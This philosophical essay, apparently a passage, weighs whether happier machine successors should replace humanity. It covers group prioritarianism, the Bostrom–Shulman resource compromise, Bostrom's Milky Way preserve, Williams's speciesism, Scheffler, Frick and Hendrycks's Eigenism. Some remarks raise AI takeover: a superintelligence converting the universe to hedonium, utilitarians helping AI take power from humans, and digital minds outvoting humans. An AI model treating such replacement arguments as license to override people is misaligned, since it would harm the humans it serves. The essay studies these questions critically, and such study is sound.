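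Protecting self-aware beings rather than humans, as Singer does, would not favor humans over the machines, since the machines would presumably be self-aware too. Some philosophers instead defend loyalty to one's own species as similar to loyalty to one's family. A mother can save her own child before two strangers' children without thinking that her child's welfare is worth more than theirs. Her loyalty may justify her choice, but it doesn't make the outcome better, and the machines could be just as loyal to one another.

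## Dividing resources between humans and machines

Counting only human welfare protects humanity, but it also makes a machine's agony irrelevant. Hong looks for a theory that counts the machines' welfare and still favours keeping humans. He thinks there may be values other than welfare, and good reasons not to bring about the best outcome. But he doesn't want the defence of humanity to depend on them, because what he calls "Team Humanity" should also have room for people who are both welfarists and consequentialists.

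Hong's theory, group prioritarianism, gives extra weight to worse-off groups, much as ordinary prioritarianism gives extra weight to worse-off individuals. Suppose two equally qualified and equally well-off people want the same job, and one belongs to a historically marginalised group. Many people think hiring that person would do more good. Or suppose a town can either protect the habitat of 100 polar bears, who would each have 5 units of welfare a year, or build a shopping mall that gives 1,000 humans one extra unit each. The mall adds more welfare, but many people would save the bears. Hong explains both judgements as fairness between groups, which a welfarist can accept, although one could also explain them by appealing to justice or biodiversity.

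The explanation fits the job case better than the bear case. If someone would also save a rare orchid, which has no welfare, concern for a badly-off group probably isn't why they want to save the bears.

### The best split

Hong adds up the welfare of all the machines and, separately, the welfare of all the humans. He then applies the same concave function *g* to each total, which means that *g* rises ever more slowly as the total grows, and adds the results:

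value of the outcome = *g*(machines' total) + *g*(humans' total)

An extra unit of welfare therefore adds less value if it goes to a group that already has a lot. Once the machines have enough, a small gain in human welfare can be worth more than a large gain in machine welfare.

In Hong's example, machines are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, so if 1% of all resources gives humans one unit of welfare, it gives machines 1,000. If *g* is the square root and humans get *x*% of the resources, the value is √(1,000 × (100 − *x*)) + √*x*. This comes to 316.2 if humans get nothing, 316.4 if they get 0.1%, and 315.6 if they get 1%. The human share that gives the highest value is very close to 0.1%.

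With a logarithm, which flattens out faster, humans get half the resources. The logarithm of 1,000 times a number is the logarithm of 1,000 plus the logarithm of the number, so the machines' efficiency only adds a constant, which is the same however we divide the resources. The split is therefore exactly 50/50 at any level of efficiency, though Hong describes it as close to 50/50.

Both functions belong to a family that, according to *Eigenism*, welfare economists often use to model prioritarianism. In this family, an extra unit is worth *w*^(−*r*) to a group whose total is *w*, and the curvature *r* sets how quickly that worth declines. The square root has a curvature of ½ and the logarithm a curvature of 1. Suppose machines are *k* times as efficient as humans, and that humans get resources *x* and machines get *y*. At the best split, a little more would do equal good in either place, so

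*k* × (*ky*)^(−*r*) = *x*^(−*r*), and therefore *y*/*x* = *k*^((1 − *r*)/*r*).

If *r* is 2 and *k* is 1,000, the ratio is 1,000^(−½), or about 1 to 32 in favour of the humans, who get about 97%. Other values give these results:

| Curvature *r* | Humans' share, machines 1,000 times as efficient | Humans' share, machines 10,000 times as efficient | Total welfare forgone in the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
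| 0 (total utilitarianism) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% |

When the curvature is below 1, more efficient machines get a larger share, and when it is above 1, they get a smaller one. Hong chose the square root for its simplicity, and his examples about jobs and polar bears suggest that *g* is concave but not how concave it is. So he shows that a welfarist can consistently favour keeping some humans, but the theory doesn't determine how many.

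With a square root, the best division may not keep even one human. In Hong's sequence of exchanges, which starts with 100 humans, the best share would be a tenth of a human, and removing the last human raises the value from 315.6 to 316.2. A world that starts with 1,000 humans should keep one, and a world that starts with a million should keep about a thousand.

### Why creating a new group adds nothing

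Hong also has to repair a flaw in the formula. Because *g* flattens out, two moderate totals are worth more than one large total, so splitting a group can raise the value of an outcome even if nobody gains. Suppose a group has a total welfare of 1,000, half of which belongs to its bald members. The other members start to oppress the bald members, who become a separate group and whose total falls from 500 to 400. If *g* is the square root, the value of the outcome rises from 31.6 to 42.4. Hong calls this kind of result ridiculous.

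He therefore adds the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which we cannot compare populations that contain different groups. It extends Narveson's slogan from people to groups, so that we favour making groups happy but are neutral about making happy groups. On this principle, creating a new group of machines doesn't make the world better, however happy they are. But oppressing bald people until they form a group doesn't make the world worse either, which Hong admits is unsavoury. He could avoid this result with a weaker principle that also counts total and average welfare. But that principle might also support replacing humanity, so he keeps the strong one.

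Suppose a society can carry on without machines, share its resources with them, or create them and die out. Sharing and dying out both involve a human group and a machine group, because even if humans die out, they will have existed. Hong can therefore compare the two and conclude that dying out is worse. Carrying on without machines involves only a human group, so it cannot be compared with either of the other futures.

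Hong's theory therefore never implies that replacing humanity is worse than carrying on without machines. On this theory, replacement is wrong only because sharing would be better. If any machines the society built would inevitably drive humans out, sharing would be impossible, and the theory would give no reason to prefer carrying on. Shulman and Bostrom report a more direct argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar. He thinks humans have reason not to create beings with a greater potential for welfare, because such beings would have the stronger claim to scarce resources once they existed.

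### Which groups count

Humanity's share also depends on how we sort individuals into groups. The theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and total utilitarianism if everyone belongs to one group. Both favour a world of machines. If humans are a single group, their share depends on the number of machine groups. A logarithm gives every group an equal share, so humans get half if there is one machine group and 10% if there are nine. With a square root and nine machine groups, humans get about 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so there could be many machine groups.

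Hong suggests that a grouping is more likely to matter if it helps explain large differences in welfare. The distinction between humans and super-beneficiaries does this, unlike having a surname that begins with K. But someone might propose a group of everyone with exactly as much welfare as Bob. Hong replies that we can dismiss this group because it would be absurd to give its members priority for belonging to it. He doesn't think we can decide which groups count without relying on such judgements about who should get what. In an earlier draft, posted under the initials FSH, he doubted that a good theory of grouping was possible.

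Hong compares this to David Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened if things had been different. We evaluate these statements by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours, but we judge similarity partly by which of the statements we already accept. This may be a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it makes group prioritarianism less useful in an argument about replacement. Someone who thinks machines should get everything can deny that humans are a group that deserves priority, and Hong's method gives her no independent reason to change her mind. He says openly that he takes the wrongness of sacrificing humanity as a starting point.

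### Humanity's past

Parfit objected that average utilitarianism makes the value of having children depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Hong considers a similar objection to his own theory, group prioritarianism. Suppose Asim is Egyptian, Brandon is not, and they are equally well off. If Egyptians once had a golden age, group prioritarianism may imply that we should give a chocolate bar to Brandon rather than Asim.

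Hong thinks a theory should take account of history in this way, since past oppression seems relevant to reparations. He also points out that, unlike average utilitarianism, his theory doesn't imply that adding good lives makes things worse.

But counting the past puts humanity at a disadvantage, because humans have a long history and machines have none. Suppose past humans enjoyed as much welfare as future humans could get from 10% of the resources now available. With a logarithm, humanity's share of those resources falls from 50% to 45%. With a square root, it falls to zero, even if past humans enjoyed only as much welfare as 0.1% of the resources could provide. Past welfare hardly matters if we are dividing the whole accessible universe, since human history is tiny by comparison. But if we are dividing the Earth's resources over the next few centuries, humans may already have had more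 than their share.

### The Few and The Masses

The objection that Hong finds most worrying concerns two groups. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and The Masses are an astronomically large population whose lives are barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the welfare of everyone in The Masses or create one more member of The Few, whose life would be just okay. Hong says that if *g* is concave enough and The Masses are numerous enough, his theory favours creating the extra royal. This is because The Masses have so much welfare in total that they count as the better-off group, even though each member has very little.

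This doesn't happen with either of the functions he uses. Suppose The Few have a total of 400, the newcomer would add 10, and The Masses have a total of one million. With a square root, creating the newcomer adds 0.25 to the value and doubling the welfare of The Masses adds 414. With a logarithm, the gains are 0.02 and 0.69, and the gain from doubling stays at 0.69 however large The Masses are. The gain from doubling shrinks towards zero as The Masses grow only when the curvature is above 1. With a curvature of 2, creating the newcomer adds over 100 times as much value as the doubling does. The objection therefore applies to the functions that give humans nearly everything, but not to those that give them half or less.

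Hong offers two replies. The first is to stop summing welfare within groups and use a variable value view, on which the average matters more as a group grows, so that The Masses would count as badly off. The second is to accept the verdict. He says humans are The Few compared with insects, so a theory that always favoured The Masses might require us to give everything to insects. But we are The Masses compared with the machines, so a theory that always favoured The Few might require us to give everything to them. He considers his view a reasonable middle ground and remarks that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival". Our interest in surviving gives us a reason to want the theory to be true, but it isn't evidence for the theory.

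### One ten-thousandth for humanity

Hong finds it striking that, if machines were 10,000 times as efficient, a square root would give humans 0.01%, the same figure as in Shulman and Bostrom's paper. Shulman and Bostrom use the figure to illustrate a compromise between giving everything to humans and giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and didn't derive it from a theory of value. If humans get 0.01% and super-beneficiaries get the rest, a total utilitarian gets about 99.99% of what she wants. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human perspective, the result may be at least 90% as desirable as humans getting everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

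They argue that both sides should prefer this division to a gamble between the extremes before anyone knows which side will prevail. It also hedges against moral error and takes account of people's disagreements about ethics. They say it could be a wise compromise "whether or not it is optimal at the level of fundamental moral theory".

The 90% figure assumes that humans would be nearly satisfied with a very small part of a very large total. That is plausible for people who want long, excellent lives for themselves and their families. But for someone who wants as much human welfare as possible, and thinks that twice the resources could support twice as many happy humans, the compromise is only 0.01% as good as giving humans everything.

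In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest several minimum shares, starting with the one they find easiest to defend. Everybody should have at least a fantastically good life. Each person should also have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or 0.001% in total for ten billion people. Present-day humanity should also control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10%. A total utilitarian would give up almost nothing by accepting the first two, but she would give up about a tenth of what she wants by accepting the last.

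Shulman and Bostrom think such a division would be harder to maintain than to describe. If every mind received the same basic income, rapid copying could push the payment below what a human needs to live. If every mind had a vote, digital minds would soon control taxes and property. Societies could limit copying, just as they would probably limit births if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement.

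It's unclear whether giving minds such preferences would be acceptable. Shulman and Bostrom point out that programmers have to give a machine some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. They also compare humans to minorities that people already support at considerable expense, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But Bostrom and Shulman later warn that an AI's consent does not reliably protect its interests if somebody engineered that consent. So the machines' support for humanity's share would not by itself show that the share was fair to them.

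### A galaxy set aside

Bostrom makes a similar proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines asking a superintelligent AI to do whatever is morally right. If maximising pleasure is right, the AI might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and everyone would probably die. He suggests converting everything except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". A hundred billion other galaxies would still be full of pleasure, while humans and animals could flourish in this one for billions of years. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) notes that people would have this choice only if they could decide what the AI values. An AI bound to discover and follow the true morality would not keep a preserve for humans if doing so were wrong.

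Bostrom says he would be inclined to choose the preserve. He concedes that this means not always putting moral permissibility first, but thinks the choice is consistent with giving morality great weight. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. The other galaxies are the same either way, so in his view only what happens in the Milky Way matters to the choice. If the preserve contains, say, 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, he argues, choosing it would be far worse than every other immoral act in history. Excusing it because most of the universe is already full of pleasure would be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and objects only to the claim that it is consistent with taking morality so seriously.

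His argument assumes that the value of pleasure in the Milky Way does not depend on how much there is elsewhere. That is true under total utilitarianism, a form of which Bostrom's example supposes is correct, so the objection succeeds on those terms. Under group prioritarianism, however, the welfare machines already have in other galaxies matters, and Hong could justify keeping a preserve, though it would have to be much smaller than Bostrom's. If machines are 10²¹ times as efficient, as Häggström's numbers suggest, a square root gives humans about one ten-billionth of the Milky Way, or a few dozen stars.

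### Whether a small share is enough

A few dozen stars could still support far more people than are alive today. If the alternative is extinction, a share like this would answer two of the main worries about replacement, because people now alive could have excellent lives and humanity would continue. (Longtermists have since proposed other ways to divide space.)

On Earth alone, a small share of resources would support far fewer people. If the planet could otherwise support ten billion people, a square root would leave only ten million and give the rest of the resources to machines. Like Shiller's token human population, this would not strictly be replacement, but it would grant most of what proponents of replacement argue for. Hong's assumptions also do not rule out killing people to reach that number. Under those assumptions, human welfare matters only for the group as a whole, so killing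 most people could be an improvement if it freed enough resources for the machines. Living people would therefore still need rights to protect them.

Neither proposal gives humans a share simply because they are human. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise depends partly on the fact that many people care about humanity and have the power to resist, so a total utilitarian who was certain of her theory and had complete control would have little reason to keep to it. Hong's argument doesn't depend on who has power, but it protects humans only as one badly-off group among others. If polar bears deserve consideration as a group, then presumably every other sentient species does too. With several thousand such groups, a logarithm would give humanity the same share as polar bears, which would be less than a thousandth of the resources rather than half.

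## Valuing humanity for its own sake

People can want humanity to continue without believing that humans have more welfare than machines would. Several philosophers defend this attitude, some as a form of loyalty to our own kind. If they are right, we could have good reason to refuse a world of machines even if it contained far more welfare than ours.

### Taking our own side

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reconstructs the argument and replies to its critics. Williams begins by denying that there is a cosmic point of view. Nothing matters to the universe, so humans cannot be more or less important to it than machines, but they can matter more to us. For most people, "it's a human being" is a reason to treat someone differently, and Williams thinks it can be a reason without further justification.

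Philosophers such as Singer want a further reason to value humans. They think that what we owe a being depends on properties such as sentience or rationality, whatever its species. Williams calls this view personism and asks why these properties should count rather than others. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value that. If they are "simply better", personists need to say what that means without imagining that our properties are "being cheered on by the universe". According to *The Human Prejudice*, a University of Oregon page about his lecture, Williams accuses his opponents of projecting human attitudes onto the universe.

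*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of critical notes, asks why opponents of speciesism would need a cosmic point of view. A person who thinks humans are no more important than other beings also judges from a human standpoint. This seems right. Singer can say that he, a human, cares about pain whoever feels it, and invite other humans to agree. So Williams's argument shows that loyalty to humans needs no more justification than impartiality does, but it doesn't show that impartiality is a mistake.

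Williams also attacks the imaginary observer, used by some utilitarians to explain impartial judgement, who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thinks this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by the observer would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that the observer would also feel the world's happiness. Grau answers that pleasure would be little consolation to anyone in such torment, and compares Dostoevsky's Alyosha, who would not make everyone happy if that required torturing one child to death. But if the observer could not bear our world, it would presumably prefer a world of machines that never suffer. Williams can reply only that we should not take the observer as our guide.

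In Williams's best-known example, which is close to the case of replacement, aliens who are wiser and better than we are conclude that the universe would be improved if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. Williams suspects that personists might collaborate with them. People who resisted could appeal to loyalty to their species, much as a people may defend its culture against a group that wants to absorb it. Savulescu agrees that humans could justifiably resist being killed, but his reason is that self-interest can outweigh a moral duty to die. Self-interest does not explain why anyone would object to Shiller's voluntary extinction, in which everybody lives out a comfortable life. Loyalty to the species might explain it, because people can be loyal to something that will outlast them.

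Nina Panickssery makes a more personal case in *Why I am not a successionist*. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires biological humans. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, a preference she attributes to biology. She prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and feels the same way about her species. She doesn't think other people should prefer her family to their own, but she expects them to want the freedom to prefer their own families, and to share her wish for humanity to exist.

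Being inborn does not justify a preference. People may also have an inborn urge to hurt their rivals, and most of them work hard to restrain it. Panickssery could answer that, after careful thought, people usually disown the urge to hurt rivals but not their love for their families. Her argument should therefore persuade those who already share the preference, probably a large majority, but it gives others no reason to acquire it. Like other kinds of loyalty, the preference gives her a reason to refuse to make way for the machines, but it does not show that their world would be worse.

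### The comparison with racism

A racist could describe his feelings in Panickssery's words, with "race" in place of "species". Williams replies that racists have usually either discriminated without giving any reason or offered rationalisations, such as false claims about intelligence. People who favour humans, by contrast, say openly that they do, and mostly don't offer any further justification.

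Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident, since a racist could drop the false claims and treat race as a basic reason. Grau accepts that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is innocent, and thinks it shows only how deep the attitude goes. We might try to justify the attitude by praising language or culture, for example, but we may value those partly because they are human, which would explain why further justification is hard to find.

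Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, since it is just a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed. He imagines that we discover half the population is made of silicon rather than carbon. Most of us probably wouldn't mind much, and he takes this to show that we never cared about species. Grau replies that it shows only that we don't care about the biologist's concept of a species. The ordinary concept of a human being is older than genetics and would include both halves of the population.

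This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it weakens the case against machine successors. If our silicon neighbours are human in the sense that matters, then being made of silicon does not make a successor an outsider. But a newly built machine may lack the life that these neighbours share with the rest of us.

Williams saw another difference between animals and oppressed human groups, which is that oppressed groups can come to speak for themselves but other animals never will. Machines might also speak for themselves. If a machine asked how much its pain counts, many people would find it uncomfortable to answer that it counts for less because the machine isn't human.

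However, loyalty to humans does not require treating anyone else badly. Grau, who finds the arguments against factory farming utterly convincing, claims only that being human is one of the things that can matter morally. He allows that a non-human animal might sometimes have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. Someone with his view could insist on decent treatment for every machine that exists and still not want machines to replace humanity.

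A critic might answer that we would call a man racist for wanting no more children of some race to be born, even if he treated everyone alive well. But he objects to those children existing. The people of a small nation can want it to survive without wanting there to be fewer foreigners, and it would be odd to call them racist for that. Those who want humanity to survive are more like that nation's people, as long as they don't use survival as an excuse for taking everything.

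### Why we want others to live after us

Samuel Scheffler offers a reason to care about later generations that does not depend on kinship. Danaher retells two of Scheffler's thought experiments. In the first, you will live a long, normal life, but you know that thirty days after your death an asteroid will destroy all human life. Scheffler thinks that many of your projects would come to seem pointless, even though the asteroid would not shorten your life. In the second, nobody dies early, but everyone is infertile, so the people now alive are the last. He expects despair in this case too.

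The infertility case is more relevant to replacement because it resembles voluntary extinction. None of our friends or children dies early in it, so grief for them can't be the whole explanation. We seem to want strangers we will never meet to go on living lives like ours and to look after what we value. Scheffler concludes that our idea of a good life assumes a place in "an ongoing chain of lives and generations". A false belief in such a chain wouldn't be enough. If someone offered you a pill that would make you wrongly believe that people would follow you, the offer wouldn't reassure you.

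All of this relies on predictions about feelings. Danaher shares these feelings and admits that people who don't are unlikely to be moved by his argument. A generation that freely decided to be the last, for what it thought was a good reason, might also be calmer than one that had no choice because it was infertile.

The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that Scheffler's view makes life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation's life has meaning only if another generation follows, and the last one loses everything. Since humanity will end some day, every generation's life would risk losing its meaning. Antti Kauppinen finds it unlikely that the troubles of a remote last generation could take the meaning from our lives. His reply is reassuring if humanity ends millions of years from now, but replacement would bring the last human generation much closer.

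Scheffler's argument can also support two conclusions. If the end of humanity is bad because it would make our own lives less meaningful, that is a harm to people now alive, and a total utilitarian can count it and still find that the machines' happiness outweighs it. If our despair at the prospect of humanity's end is instead a sign that we value humanity's future in itself, the loss would remain even if a drug cured the despair.

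### Humanity as something to conserve

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, develops the second idea. He compares two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things being equal. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable as an end and not only for what it produces, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. He sees humanity's value as similar to that of natural wonders and great works of art.

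The two reasons lead to opposite conclusions about replacement. Machines may be the best way to get as many happy lives as possible, but creating them wouldn't achieve the aim of conserving humanity, however happy they were. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws a similar contrast between adding flourishing lives and conserving existing things of value. He points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity doesn't go extinct. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them.

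Conserving something generally means keeping it even when it could be traded for something better. A town with a medieval cathedral would not normally pull it down because an architect could use the stone to build two finer ones. Frick's view therefore contradicts the first premise of the argument for replacement, welfarism, without giving human welfare any extra weight. But the town might pull the cathedral down to save a thousand lives, and the comparison doesn't show how much welfare humanity's survival is worth or how many humans there should be. A cathedral with few visitors is still conserved, so the token population that Shiller allows might be enough.

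It is also unclear what has to survive. According to *‘Humanity’*, an essay on the constitution, value and extinction of humanity, Frick leaves this question open. The essay suggests that most people, when pressed, treat humanity more like a corporate entity that is independent of its parts than as simply all living humans, and that they often build their reasons for valuing it into the definition. A university, for example, can outlive all its founding professors. Replacing humans with machines would end humanity if it is a biological species, but humanity might continue with machines as its new members if it is more like a university, with its own traditions and unfinished work.

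### Artificial heirs

Danaher uses the infertility case to argue that our successors need not be human. He thinks it shows that genes aren't what matters, because we would mind the infertility even if we had never expected to have children ourselves. Robots who shared our values could continue science, art and the relief of suffering, and might do it better. They wouldn't need oxygen or food and could live long enough to travel between stars, so the chain of generations could outlast the Sun.

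He also says that nobody would have to bear the burdens of pregnancy to create artificial offspring. However, his main point is about what they would do for our own lives now, and he does not claim that we have an overall duty to create them.

To test whether we could care about such heirs, Danaher repeats Scheffler's first thought experiment with machines. Suppose that the next generation consists entirely of androids like Data from *Star Trek*, who share our hopes and values, and that a catastrophe will destroy them thirty days after you die. Danaher expects you to feel much the same despair. Perhaps you would, but you could despair at losing the androids and still mind that they had replaced human children. A more direct test is to imagine that everyone is infertile and then learns that a generation of androids will follow. If the news completely removed people's despair, that would support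 Danaher. If it comforted them but they still felt that they had lost something, then human descendants matter in a way that androids cannot replace.

Another difficulty is how similar to us the heirs could be. Scheffler thinks that human vulnerability is so important to our values that we can hardly imagine a life without it. Danaher replies that robots could still have accidents, run out of power or suffer a violent attack, and that science and art do not depend on our biology. But much of what people pass on does depend on it, including recipes, lullabies and ways of burying the dead. Danaher also insists that the heirs' abilities should be at most slightly beyond the human range. This makes them much less like super-beneficiaries, so the machines with the best claim to be our heirs may not be the ones with the most welfare.

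Not everyone who values humanity could accept Danaher's heirs. Panickssery prefers her relatives to strangers who resemble them, so she considers resemblance insufficient. But people come to love adopted children as their own, and she or her descendants might come to feel that way about machines that had grown up among them. Williams's loyalty could also extend to such machines if the ordinary idea of a human being came to include them. For all these views, the successors' connection to us seems to matter more than what they are made of.

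### Weighting welfare by connection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has turned this thought into a formula in *Eigenism*. Each being's welfare counts in proportion to how much of the evaluator's "pattern" that being carries. The pattern includes memories, values, relationships and habits of thought, and the evaluator may be a person, an AI system or a whole community. The value of an outcome for an evaluator with pattern *u* is

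*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is the welfare of being *i* and *c*(*i*) is its connectedness to the pattern. An egoist gives a connectedness of 1 to himself and 0 to everyone else, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same. Hendrycks thinks that the right weights lie in between.

To measure connectedness, he divides the pattern into independent pieces of information, which he calls tiles. Each tile earns credit according to its size, and its carriers split the credit equally, like the identical machines in the earlier example. In symbols,

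*c*(*i*) = Σ *H*(*X*) / (*H*(*u*) × *n*(*X*)),

where the sum covers every tile *X* that *i* carries, *H*(*X*) is the amount of information in the tile, *H*(*u*) is the amount in the whole pattern, and *n*(*X*) is the number of beings who carry the tile. If only your sister remembers a childhood holiday with you, the two of you split the credit for it.

Hendrycks uses a thought experiment to show how this view differs from utilitarianism. An engineer offers to build the mayor of Chicago a digital utility monster that turns electricity into euphoria thousands of times more intense than anything humans can feel. The mayor could pay for it by selling the city's parks. A utilitarian should support the sale if the euphoria exceeds the joy that people lose. Hendrycks thinks most of us would see the sale as a betrayal, because the mayor holds the city in trust and the monster has no connection to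 the city's laws, memories or people.

The mayor's job may explain this reaction better than Hendrycks's theory does. A mayor of Chicago shouldn't sell the parks to help people in Lagos either, even if the money would do more good there, but that doesn't mean people in Lagos matter less. No one holds a comparable office for humanity as a whole. The formula also implies that if the monster were in agony and had no connection to Chicago, its agony would count for nothing.

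Hendrycks, who also worries that some utilitarians might help AI systems take power from humans, uses the measure to argue against replacement. His appendix considers a flourishing community of *N* members and asks what happens if *M* strangers join it whose lives are barely worth living. The strangers carry only generic parts of the pattern, such as a shared language, so they take some of the credit for those parts from the existing members. The value of the outcome changes by approximately

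*M*/(*N* + *M*) × (generic share of the pattern) × (strangers' welfare − members' welfare).

Suppose that a billion people live at welfare 80, that a hundred trillion machines at welfare 1 join them, and that half the pattern is generic. The first factor is almost 1, so the value falls from 80 to about 40.5. Adding more machines would hardly change this figure. On the total view, the addition is an improvement, because the sum of welfare rises from 80 billion to over 100 trillion.

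### Strangers and heirs

The appendix covers only newcomers who are less happy than the existing members. If the newcomers are happier, the last factor becomes positive and adding them makes the outcome better. This second case is the relevant one because the usual argument for replacement assumes that the machines would be happier than humans.

Under the simplified measure, each carrier's welfare counts for an equal share of a tile, so the credit for the tile adds up to its share of the pattern multiplied by the average welfare of its carriers. A tile that nobody carries contributes nothing. Both results follow from Hendrycks's formula, though he does not state them. Suppose the pattern has two equal tiles, 100 humans at welfare 80 carry both, and 900 machines at welfare 100 may also exist.

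| Who exists | First tile | Second tile | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Machines only, carrying one tile | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Humans with machines that carry one tile | 98 | 80 | 89 |
| Machines only, carrying both tiles | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Humans with machines that carry both tiles | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The theory therefore counts against replacement by strangers, because half the pattern would disappear. It supports adding happy machines that share something with us, as long as humans remain. But if the machines carry the whole pattern, the theory ranks their world above the human one, and higher still if it contains no humans. Average utilitarianism has the same implication. The number of heirs also makes no difference, since a single machine that carried both tiles at welfare 100 would also score 100.

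The heirs would not need a very close connection to humanity. Machines with welfare of 100 would need to carry just over 80% of the pattern to outscore humans with welfare of 80. If the machines had 100 times a human's welfare, just over 1% would be enough, and machines that had learned from human books and letters might well carry that much. The measure prevents large numbers from outweighing connection, but sufficiently intense happiness can still outweigh it.

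Hendrycks clearly doesn't want this result. He writes that a living being carries more of its own pattern than anything else does, and that the community should protect humans and AI systems in their current forms. As long as people have memories and relationships that no machine shares, replacing them destroys part of the pattern. But he also compares deleting redundant copies of an AI to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, which leaves the play intact. If machines could copy everything that makes up a human community, the humans would be redundant in the same way.

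An optional version of the theory gives them only limited protection. It replaces the welfare of an irreplaceable being with its logarithm, which falls towards minus infinity as welfare approaches zero. If zero stands for death, no finite gain to others could justify killing that being, and Hendrycks compares this to an absolute right. However, when he extends the function to cover negative welfare, he uses the logarithm of welfare plus one, which is 0 when welfare is zero. Reducing a person's welfare from 80 to 0 then counts as a loss of only about 4.4 times her connectedness, which large enough gains to others could outweigh. This version also protects only those whom nobody could reconstruct.

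Hendrycks's rough estimates for a typical person also show how little being human matters in his theory. He gives a spouse a connectedness of 0.093, an only child 0.085, and a close AI companion, if it is sentient, 0.070. The roughly eight billion strangers on Earth have about 0.007 combined, a tenth as much as the companion. He calls the figures illustrative and gives separate reasons, based on cooperation, for not harming strangers. He points out that sharing a race adds almost nothing to connectedness, which is a good reply to the charge of tribalism. But sharing a species adds very little too, since a foreign stranger counts only about ten times as much as a chimpanzee or other non-human primate.

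Connection also fades with time, because each generation passes on only part of what it received. Hendrycks accepts that beings a million years from now will be alien to us and thinks we owe them correspondingly less. That applies to our biological descendants as much as to machines. If machines kept better records than families do, and continued to care about what was in them, they could eventually be more connected to us than our distant descendants are. The theory would then favour the machines even if they were no happier.

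## Uncertainty about whether the successors would fare well

Machines could preserve all of human culture and still feel nothing. The comparisons so far have assumed a level of welfare for the machines, often a very high one. That level would be wrong if the machines had no experiences, and far too high if their experiences were mostly bad. People might be unable to tell whether either was true, even after building the machines.

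If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a machine with goals but no experiences might have welfare. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed mostly doubted this, with a median estimate of a 10% chance that a computer system could have welfare without experience. Erler had similar doubts about the worth of unconscious successors.

### Consciousness in other materials

In a familiar argument for conscious machines, the neurons in a woman's brain are replaced, one at a time, with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. She would behave as before and report no change, so it seems she would still be conscious at the end. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, think this argument fails. A neuron responds to blood flow, to chemicals that drift through its membrane and to slow changes inside the cell, and probably only another neuron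 could copy all of that. Humanlike consciousness might therefore need a humanlike brain, though other kinds of consciousness might not.

Their own argument starts by assuming that the observable universe contains, over its whole history, at least a thousand alien species that pursue complex goals, communicate and cooperate about as well as humans do. This is a cautious figure, since it amounts to one species per billion galaxies. These species probably differ in their chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but thousands of other sets might work as well, and in clouds of sulfuric acid silicon might fill some of the roles that oxygen and nitrogen fill on Earth.

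The last step is an analogy with astronomers' assumption that, until there is evidence to the contrary, Earth has no privileged place in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel likewise assume that humans are not privileged among sophisticated species. We would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of these species were. If 20% are, they are unlikely to all share our chemistry, so consciousness can probably occur in materials quite different from ours.

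A sceptic could reply that only a conscious species can wonder whether it is lucky to be conscious, so we would find ourselves conscious however rare consciousness was. Similarly, the fact that we live on a habitable planet does not show that most planets are habitable. The argument therefore seems better at shifting the burden of proof than at showing that conscious aliens are common.

It also concerns evolved living things, not computers, and Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about how far it extends. Pober thinks we should assume that a material cannot support consciousness until we have reason to think it can, and that aliens give us no such reason about chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that consciousness doesn't require our own material, excluding silicon is arbitrary, as long as chips can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2026) calls the matter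 "complicated and uncertain" in *New Paper in Draft*.

### Consciousness and living bodies

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, argue that AI is "at best a functional mimic". In their thought experiment, an AI that claims to be conscious and afraid of death needs the same plug as an incubator holding a premature baby, who cannot claim anything. They think it is permissible to unplug the AI but not the incubator because, in their view, only the baby is a subject of experience.

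On their view, a conscious subject is a living body that actively keeps itself from falling apart. This process continues in dreamless sleep and under anaesthetic. They compare it to a pool of water, and particular feelings to waves on the surface. A computer doesn't maintain itself in this way, so on this view it isn't a subject that could have feelings.

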